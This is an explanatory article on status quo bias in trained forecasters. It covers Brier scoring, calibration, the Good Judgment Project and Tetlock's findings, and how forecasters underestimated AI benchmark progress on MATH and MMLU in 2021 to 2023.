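# Status quo bias in trained forecasters' predictions of AI progress

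## What is a status quo forecast, and who are the trained forecasters?

A status quo forecast is a prediction that the present state will continue. Status quo bias is the habit of giving that prediction too much probability. Trained forecasters have put low odds on results that AI systems then achieved, which raises the question of whether they have this bias about AI. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people researchers had identified as accurate in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, by July 2025. AI systems reached that level that month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute had collected the predictions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where 169 people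 forecast threats to humanity and related developments.

### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecasting question asks about an event or quantity that an observer can check later. It specifies a date and the criteria the organisers will use to decide the answer, which is called resolving the question. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from 2011, which asked whether Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, would leave office before 1 January 2012. The question specified that a resignation, a lost election or a lost confidence vote would each count. Forecasters answered with a probability between 0% and 100% and could revise it until the question closed.

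Some questions ask for a number, such as the highest score that any AI system will have reached on a test by a given date. A forecaster usually answers with a median, the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and often adds a low and a high estimate. Organisers commonly combine the group's answers by taking their median, which is the middle answer when they are listed in order. A single extreme answer moves the median much less than the mean. For example, answers of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 95 have a median of 40 and a mean of 49. A group median therefore does not show when a member expected something very different from the rest.

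The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the forecast probability f and the result o, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and add up the squared differences:

Brier score = Σ (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A 2.3% forecast of an event that then happens scores 1.91. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), though many publications halve them to a scale from 0 to 1.

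Under this scoring rule, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 50%, and 0.60 by saying 100%.

Even careful forecasters sometimes score badly. In September 2011 the organisers of the same tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, about the past rate of such clashes over a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored.

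One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in every 43 tries. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty should happen. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that calibration in their tournament was good overall, with the worst errors at the extreme. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, and those made in the last fifth about 90%.

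Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who answers 10% to every question, in a set where one event in ten happens, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events to expect. Statisticians call the missing skill "resolution", a word that also refers to the settling of a question. In the statistical sense, resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus this resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are.

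### Superforecasters, domain experts and the public

The contests that produced the first superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Its volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population.

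At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to twelve combinations of training and group work. At the end of the year, they took the five most accurate people from each combination and put them into five teams of twelve for the second year. The scores of these 60 "superforecasters", roughly the top 2%, did not drift back towards the average, as they should have if luck had produced the first-year results. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for untrained people working alone.

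That gap reflects both talent and circumstance. Superforecasters worked together, and they made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.4 for independent forecasters. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, which looks back over all four years, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) identify frequent updating as the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. They also describe better forecasters as more open to evidence against their own views and more fond of hard puzzles. The project chose new superforecasters at the end of each year, and according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the top performers stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row.

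All of this concerns geopolitics over short periods. The questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The XPT's questions covered outcomes from two years to many decades ahead, in technology as well as politics. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute on the tournament's biological questions, says it is an open question whether a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. She reports that the XPT had 89 superforecasters. Some earned that label in the Good Judgment Project, and others in later contests run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project.

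A domain expert is a person recruited for knowledge of a subject, whatever their forecasting record. The XPT's organisers recruited 80 experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity). The experts varied widely in seniority, and eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students. Williams warns against treating those 14 as representative of their field, because the recruiting channels favoured people already concerned about catastrophe. Expertise is also limited to a subject, so a virologist who answers a question about AI is closer to an interested outsider. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, aptly call the two sides of the tournament specialists and generalists.

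Members of the public form a third comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a sample of educated people the same kind of short-run questions, and they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile. So both superforecasters and experts know something about forecasting that educated amateurs do not, and any errors they make about AI need a more specific explanation than carelessness.

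### Two meanings of status quo bias

The phrase "status quo bias" entered economics as a claim about choices. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked them to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and to choose among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance came as cash. Others read that it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Of the students who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was in another investment.

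The groups were small (19 students read the version that began with municipal bonds), but the pattern recurred. In 46 of 66 cases across the questionnaire an option drew most support as the existing arrangement, less in a neutral list and least as a departure from something else. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the results:

share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it in a neutral list

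An option that half the people would pick from a neutral list gets about 59% when it is already in place.

These students were stating what they wanted, whereas a forecaster predicts what will happen and may have no stake in it. A person can keep an old pension plan while correctly predicting that most colleagues will switch, and a researcher who wants a breakthrough can still give one too low a probability. Experimenters detect the bias in choices by changing only which option is the default, but detecting it in forecasts requires comparing probabilities with outcomes over many questions. If forecasters give changes a 10% chance on average and 30% of those changes happen, they have favoured the status quo too much.

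Status quo bias in choices and in forecasts could have the same cause, such as the ease of imagining what already exists, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, an experiment on choices about inheritances cannot show that anybody underestimated AI.

### Benchmarks

Many forecasts about AI concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage they answer correctly. Because the problems stay the same, people can compare systems from different years. The scores are public and numerical, so forecasts about them are easy to check.

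Three benchmarks recur in the forecasts from 2021 and 2022. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, which the system must answer without a list of options. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), an essay on the early forecasting contests, calls MATH and MMLU the most notable benchmarks in those contests.

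Every such score has a ceiling of 100%. The practical ceiling is often a little lower, because even a system that solves every problem loses marks where the answer key is wrong. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor. MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%, while guessing on MATH earns almost nothing. Near the ceiling, the score can barely reflect further improvement, because the successor to a system at 95% can gain at most five points, however much more capable it is.

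### The level stays, or the trend stays

When a quantity is already changing, a status quo forecast can mean two things. It can be a no-change forecast, that the latest value will still be the value on the resolution date, or a trend forecast, that the recent rate of change will continue. If the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 30% to 40% in three successive years, the no-change forecast for the next year would be 40% and the trend forecast would be 50%.

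| Year | Best score so far | No-change forecast | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20% | | |
| 2020 | 30% | | |
| 2021 | 40% | | |
| 2022 | | 40% | 50% |
| 2023 | | 40% | 60% |
| 2024 | | 40% | 70% |

One forecaster expects the latest score to persist and the other expects the trend to persist, so three years out their predictions differ by 30 points. A person who predicts 50% for 2024 falls between them, expecting scores to rise, but at only a third of their recent pace. Whether this counts as status quo bias depends on which baseline the critic uses and on what then happens.

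Both baselines have weaknesses. The trend forecast eventually gives impossible values, since adding ten points a year to 40% in 2021 gives 110% in 2028. It also depends on how many past years the forecaster counts as recent. The no-change forecast needs no such decisions, but for a series that has risen every year it predicts a sudden stop. The Forecasting Research Institute used both as simple algorithms to compare with the people in the XPT. In its probability training, the Good Judgment Project told forecasters to extrapolate continuous quantities over time, so its superforecasters were familiar with trend forecasts.

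Yes/no questions are harder to place in this scheme. If an event has not yet happened, the no-change forecast is that it will not happen before the deadline, and there may be no series to extend. In 2022, a forecaster who wanted a trend for the Olympiad question had to build one from other data, such as scores on easier mathematics tests, and then judge how high those scores would have to rise before a gold medal was achievable. The first superforecasters earned that label mostly on yes/no questions, such as whether a leader would lose power or a clash would occur within a few months.

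## Why does expecting little change work in geopolitics?

Most governments in power today will still be in power in three months, and most hostile neighbours will not go to war in that time. So if the deadline is near, a forecaster will usually be right by answering "no" to every question about whether a government will fall or a war will start.

### The arithmetic of short deadlines

Suppose that a country has a 5% chance of a coup in any given year, and that the risk is constant. The chance of a year without a coup is then 95%. A quiet year consists of four quiet quarters in a row, so the chance of one quiet quarter is the fourth root of 0.95, or 0.987. That leaves a chance of about 1.3% that a coup happens within the quarter. For a yearly probability p and a period of T years, the formula is:

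chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Yearly probability | One month | One quarter | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 16% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The formula also explains why the best forecasters lowered their estimates on the South China Sea question as the weeks passed. If nothing happens in the first two months, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% for the remaining two.

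Someone who knows only the past rate can score well on such questions. If the true chance is 1.3%, the expected Brier score is 0.0252 for a forecast of 1.3%, 0.0255 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.040 for a forecast of 10%. Because 0% scores almost as well as the correct answer, a person who rounds every small risk down to zero will look like an excellent forecaster until one of the events happens.

Political questions also vary widely in difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog essay on the limits of prediction, gives the example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, which might deserve odds of 99 to 1 against or longer. A match between the best and worst teams in a league might be only 90 to 10. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat always answering 50% by 0.13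 points on the halved Brier scale. In sport, prediction markets beat that baseline by 0.04. Some of the larger gain on Metaculus presumably comes from recognising events that almost never happen.

### Rules that beat the experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compared political experts' forecasts with those of simple rules. Each participant spread ten points across three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The project ran for almost 20 years and collected 27,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015).

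Tetlock compared these forecasts with rules that anyone could apply mechanically, such as predicting that the recent past of each case would continue. He also compared them with a statistical model (a generalised autoregressive distributed lag model) that predicts a variable from its own earlier values and those of related variables. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many experts did worse than chance and that simple extrapolation beat all of them. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the rules. In these accounts, the statistical model did best by a wide margin. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that an observer who knows how often each outcome occurs should predict the most common one.

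The experts lost partly because they expected too much change. According to CXO Advisory, they underestimated the probability that the status quo would continue, and they overpredicted rare events more than educated non-specialists did. This is the opposite of status quo bias. One likely reason is that a person who knows a country well can think of many plausible ways for its government to fall.

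The success of "extrapolation" does not by itself favour no-change forecasts over trend forecasts, since both predict that a government six years in office will stay there. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that he does not regard subject experts as useless, but that they have trouble beating simple extrapolation on some categories of question. Individual forecasters later had the same trouble in the XPT.

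### What the Good Judgment Project taught

The Good Judgment Project's hour-long training taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases. To estimate whether a president will lose power by December, a trainee would count how often presidents of similar countries had lost power over a similar number of months. Counting this way usually leads forecasters to predict no change, because most comparison classes in geopolitics contain far more quiet periods than upheavals. The module also covered averaging several estimates and using historical data cautiously, but none of the lessons that Kokotajlo quotes is an instruction to favour the status quo.

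The project assigned the training at random, and it improved accuracy in all four years. The researchers also asked trained forecasters to tag their written explanations with the principles they had used. Forecasters tagged 69% of the explanations, and using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the training, because forecasters chose their own tags and good forecasters may have been more likely to tag this principle.

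Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the "outside view", the frequency in similar cases, and then adjust for the details of the case. Kokotajlo doubts that the first step is enough. Half of the project's forecasters had learned to use comparison classes, and the project's combined forecasts still did at least as well as the best individuals. He infers that using the outside view as often as possible would not have beaten them.

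The tournament's organisers also made life harder for anyone who always said "no". They picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded most of the safest cases. They do not appear to have published the share of questions that resolved to no change. As a much smaller sample, Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist* lists eight of the company's forecasts about 2023, all of them correct. In six, the existing situation continued:

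- Ruling-party candidates won in Nigeria and Turkey.
- Vladimir Putin stayed in power.
- Britain held no general election.
- No clash took place over Taiwan.
- Russia detonated no nuclear device.

The other two questions concerned economic growth. Eight questions, reported by the company that answered them, can't establish a share for tournaments in general, but they show that a forecaster can get every question right mostly by expecting things to stay as they are.

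### The advice to be conservative

Armstrong and colleagues turned this kind of caution into a general rule, the Golden Rule of Forecasting, which tells forecasters to be conservative. At first they took this to mean predicting less change when uncertain, but they dropped that version because it led to contradictions. If a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment, economists have good grounds to expect faster growth, and a forecaster who shrinks the growth estimate ignores those grounds. The final version defines a conservative forecast as one "consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past".

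The rule comes with a checklist of 28 guidelines. Armstrong and colleagues found 105 papers that compared forecasts made with and without one of them, and 102 supported the guideline. Following a guideline cut the error by 31% on average. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), their reply to critics, reports this as a 44% increase in error from breaking the rule once. The two figures describe the same gap, since an error cut from 100 to 69 must rise by about 45% to return to 100. Support for the guidelines is very uneven, and for several of them only one paper measured the size of the effect.

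The guidelines on trends are closest to the status quo heuristic. Damping a trend means forecasting a smaller change than the past trend implies. In eight papers that tested damping on variable or unstable series, it reduced error by 12% on average and improved accuracy in all but one. Dropping the trend altogether helped when experts believed the forces at work pushed the other way. Armstrong and Collopy tested this in 1993 on twenty such yearly series from the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods. Without the trend, the median error fell by 18% for forecasts one year ahead and by 40% for forecasts six years ahead.

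Armstrong and colleagues describe cases where expecting little change is wrong. A seller of baked beans with a small market share who cuts the price by 20% should expect sales to rise, because economists know how buyers respond to prices. Forecasters should also expect change when a government abolishes a tariff or a company launches a much better product. The most relevant exception for technology is Moore's Law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist, so assuming a slowdown without strong evidence would not be conservative. But they also advise damping a trend towards zero when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. A forecaster with three years of data on a fast-improving technology could therefore use the same checklist to justify either continuing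 the trend or damping it.

Much therefore depends on what counts as knowledge, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss the UN climate panel's warming forecasts as the product of invalid methods, although the physics of greenhouse gases is accumulated knowledge about a cause of warming. Other forecasting researchers objected to the rule in the same journal. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* accepts several of the guidelines but argues that the word "conservative" may mislead, and that researchers still need to work out how far the guidelines apply to probabilities. That second point matters for political tournaments, where forecasters give probabilities, because most of the measured gains come from forecasts of quantities such as sales. *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), a reply with nearly the same title as the original paper,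 points to the importance of highly improbable events.

### Upheavals that forecasters missed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 surprised many observers. In a podcast from 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville recalled thinking in January that Russia probably would not invade because an invasion did not make sense. He attributes the mistake to "mirror imaging", or assuming that other people see a situation as he does. He changed his mind as Russia gathered blood supplies and altered its conscription rules. Many specialists made a similar mistake. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of expert writing before the war, finds that analysts thought an invasion improbable because Russia stood to lose so much, and that they underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks. They relied on a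 theory of Putin's interests at least as much as on how often such invasions had happened.

Group forecasts gave higher odds of an invasion. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that its crowd put the probability of an invasion during 2022 at 35% on 12 December, 52% on 18 January and 89% on 22 February. The forecasts that Alexander compares in *Mantic Monday* ranged from about 48% to 60% about ten days before the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* judges that Metaculus did better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, but adds that differences in question wording may explain the gap. Some superforecasters were slow to see the war coming, but this evidence does not show that the group as a whole gave it low odds just before the invasion.

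A forecaster could have started from a low past rate and still made a good forecast. Suppose the starting chance of an invasion is 1.3% a quarter, and a huge build-up of troops precedes nine in ten invasions but occurs in only one in fifty quiet quarters. The build-up is then 45 times as likely before an invasion as in a quiet quarter, so seeing one raises the probability of invasion to about 37%. If build-ups are often bluffs and occur in one quiet quarter in ten, the probability rises to only about 10%. Forecasters who agree on the past rate can therefore still differ widely about a war, depending on how common they think bluffs are.

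Superforecasters missed more clearly in June 2016, when they gave a 23% chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union, for a Brier score of 1.19. A short deadline usually makes change less likely, but that mattered little here because the vote was certain to take place and had only two possible results. The relevant evidence was past referendums and the errors in their polls.

Forecasters sometimes expect an upheaval without knowing when it will happen. According to Hanania, a political commentator, the Metaculus crowd gave Kabul a 60% chance of falling by 2026 until a week before it fell in August 2021. If that chance were spread evenly over the years to 2026, it would be less than half a percent in any given week.

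A single miss is some evidence of bias. Suppose two forecasters each give many events a 10% chance. The first forecaster's events happen 10% of the time, while the second has a status quo bias and their events happen 30% of the time. If we don't know which forecaster we are looking at, each event that happens triples the odds that it is the biased one. Each event that doesn't happen lowers those odds by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it takes between four and five of these to cancel one miss. Invasions get far more attention than invasions that never happened, so anyone who judges forecasters by famous surprises will overestimate their bias.

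### When the habit stops working

The table of coup probabilities shows that expecting little change can fail when the period is long or the yearly risk is high. At a yearly risk of 5%, "no" is right about 99% of the time over a quarter but only about 60% of the time over a decade. At a yearly risk of 50%, "no" is still the better answer for a single quarter but almost certainly wrong over five years. A forecaster who has practised on deadlines of a few months has had little reason to notice how much the length of the period matters.

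For quantities, the choice between a no-change forecast and a trend forecast depends on how steady the movement is. Let d be the average change per year, s the typical size (standard deviation) of the yearly departures from that average, and n the number of past yearly changes on record. If the departures are independent of one another, the expected squared errors T years ahead are:

no-change forecast: s²T + d²T²

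trend forecast: s²T + (s²/n)T²

The first term is the same for both methods and comes from surprises that neither can predict. The second term is the error from ignoring the trend in the no-change forecast, and the error from estimating the trend from limited data in the other. The no-change forecast is more accurate whenever d is smaller than s/√n.

Suppose a president's approval rating has drifted up by one point a year over four years, with typical departures of six points. The threshold, s/√n, is 3, so the forecaster should ignore the drift. Now suppose another quantity has risen by ten points a year over the same period, with typical departures of four. The threshold is 2, far below the trend, so the forecaster should extrapolate. Three years ahead, the typical error is about 31 points for the no-change forecast and 9 for the trend forecast. These formulas are consistent with the evidence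 for damping trends in unstable series, and with the exception for Moore's Law, where the trend was long and steady.

Many of the things political forecasters study barely change. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about whether borders would shift and which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, so some slow-changing variables are harder to forecast far ahead than others.

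Kokotajlo notes that people often say the world is changing too fast for historical averages to be useful, and that they have usually been wrong about geopolitics. But he says they may be right about some aspects of advanced AI, which the Good Judgment Project's short political questions did not test.

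## What did forecasters expect of MATH and MMLU in the first contests?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, began paying forecasters to predict AI progress. He put the questions on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate probabilities, and anyone could answer them until the end of September. The questions covered MATH, MMLU and two computer-vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in short videos. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures how often a system correctly classifies small images that someone has altered to fool it.

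For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt offered $5,000 per benchmark, with larger payouts for the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people answered each set of questions, so the average participant could expect about $80 for four forecasts. A score counted if a laboratory had officially announced it or researchers had published it in a paper by the deadline, even if the public could not use the system. Scores from systems trained on the test questions did not count.

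For each date, forecasters entered a probability distribution over possible scores. This distribution gives a 90% credible interval, the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result.

Many people thought MATH was out of reach. It has 12,500 problems, and the best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them. Clark (2021) described it in issue 240 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, as an area where "just scaling things up doesn't help". MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. One person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond existing systems.

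The Hypermind forecasters were more optimistic than Steinhardt. They predicted scores on MATH of 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. They expected yearly gains to grow from about 6 points to 21, so they were predicting neither no change nor a continuation of the trend, and MATH was too new to have much of a trend. Steinhardt found the numbers hard to believe and wrote that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

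### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasts' 90% credible intervals, while both vision results were inside theirs. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But the same advances in language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they would be if the outcomes were independent. Progress on the robustness benchmark was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster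 than safety.

Google published Minerva, a language model trained on technical writing, on 30 June 2022, the day the MATH question resolved. Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's second evaluation. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the forecasters would have missed by a wide margin in 2023 instead. Either way, they underestimated progress over the longer run. They expected a score of about 50% in 2025, and Minerva reached it three years earlier. By 1 January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, the figure used to resolve a Metaculus question from Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*.

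*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which Steinhardt wrote in July 2022, examines why Minerva succeeded. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it had trained on far more mathematical text than earlier models. Google also had it solve each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This voting added almost 17 points, because correct solutions agree on an answer more often than wrong ones do. Making the model nearly nine times larger added only 7 points. The MATH paper's view that size alone would not be enough was therefore largely right, but researchers found the other improvements much sooner than the forecasters expected.

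Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where scores rose more steadily than on MATH. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had scored 43.9% with a few worked examples in its prompt. In December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0%, above the forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022.

### Could Hypermind or its forecasters explain the misses?

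Hypermind limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, and Steinhardt accepted that this may have made some intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had complained about the limit at the time. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result if the platform had allowed wider distributions. On MATH, he was 90% sure that even then the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

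A rough calculation supports his distinction. The central 90% of a bell curve extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the middle. For that range to include the MMLU result, a curve centred on 57.1% would need a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is a reasonable amount of uncertainty. To include the MATH result, a curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points, which would put more than a quarter of its probability on scores below zero. Only a lopsided distribution, with most of its weight on low scores and a long tail of high ones, could have sensibly covered 50%. Lifland says he would probably have given high scores more weight if Hypermind had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus does.

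The limit on the curve's width also does little to explain why the middle of the forecasts was so low. A forecaster who wanted to cover high scores but could not widen the curve would have had to move the whole curve up.

Another objection is that many of these people were not superforecasters. Steinhardt called them professional forecasters in 2022 and "Hypermind superforecasters" in 2023, but the contest was open to anyone. He had also described Lifland as a superforecaster, and Lifland replied that he did not hold the official title. Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. Steinhardt wondered whether the best forecasters had stayed away, the prizes were too small, or experience with geopolitics was poor preparation. The contest is therefore weak evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense.

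Steinhardt had some evidence that better forecasters would also have been surprised. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using different software that did not restrict the shape of the distribution. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so the group had given roughly a one in four chance to a higher score in 2026. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent evidence.

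Lifland says little about the interface when he explains his errors. He had expected slower progress than the crowd, and he now thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements were left when GPT-3 drew new researchers to language models. He also paid too little attention to how quickly AI systems had improved on earlier language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they passed the human score in about a year and a half. After the MATH result, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

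### What machine-learning researchers expected

Researchers who build AI systems had rarely published forecasts that anyone could check. Steinhardt argued that the median researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because he had expected less progress on MATH than they did and he usually expects more progress than his colleagues. His writing from 2021, before the results, supports the first claim. The second rests on his impression of his colleagues, though some of his students thought he was understating the difference between his expectations and theirs.

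Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who works on AI, looked for firmer evidence in a 2023 review for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She found no other advance predictions by researchers about MATH or MMLU, so she turned to two surveys that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had run. These asked researchers when AI would reach milestones such as translating as well as a fluent human or beating the best players of a video game. In Cotra's account, the 2016 answers were fairly well calibrated overall, though progress was slower than the researchers had expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming.

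The researchers who answered in mid-2022 did worse. They expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class or outdo an expert on factual questions that are easy to look up. Cotra judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. She did not use published criteria, as a forecasting question would, and someone with a stricter standard for the essay could put the date later. But a moderately stricter standard would not remove the gap between months and years.

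Cotra also collected statements from researchers who had been surprised. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a US Senate committee that the leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Academics told Cotra privately that they had not expected GPT-4 to program and reason so well. These accounts are evidence that surprise was common among prominent researchers, but they do not show how common it was, because researchers who had expected the results had less reason to talk about them.

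### Who improved by June 2023?

After the first miss, Metaculus asked its own forecasters about the same two language benchmarks under the same rules (Metaculus, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*). Steinhardt also made formal forecasts. He spent an hour listing considerations with his research group, and published his reasoning and numbers on 17 July 2022.

For MATH, he first extrapolated from the score's rise of about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. But on other language benchmarks a large early jump had usually led to slower gains, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He then estimated the improvements researchers could still make to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing between its answers, and arrived at 71% again. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus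 crowd was at 74%.

For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that existing models could together beat the record. Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so a system that matched the better model on each part would score 74.2%, 6.7 points above the record. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%. Hypermind's median at the time was 72.5%, below that combined score, and he said publicly that it looked too low.

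The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further to solve problems step by step. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The table compares Hypermind's forecasts in the two rounds, and the last column shows how much of the actual rise the forecasters expected.

| Benchmark and date | Starting score | Hypermind's median | Result | Share of the rise expected |
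|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 43.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 56% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 26% |

Hypermind's forecasters improved greatly on MATH, where the result fell within their range. On MMLU they did worse than in the first year, and the result was again far outside their distribution, although they had until 14 August to update and could have read Steinhardt's warning. A contest participant, commenting on Steinhardt's evaluation, suggested that Hypermind's display of the current score next to each question may have lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants, and that some forecasts may have been left over from 2021. The same person had not answered the MMLU question in 2022 because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did, so part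 of the change that surprised outsiders had already happened inside a company.

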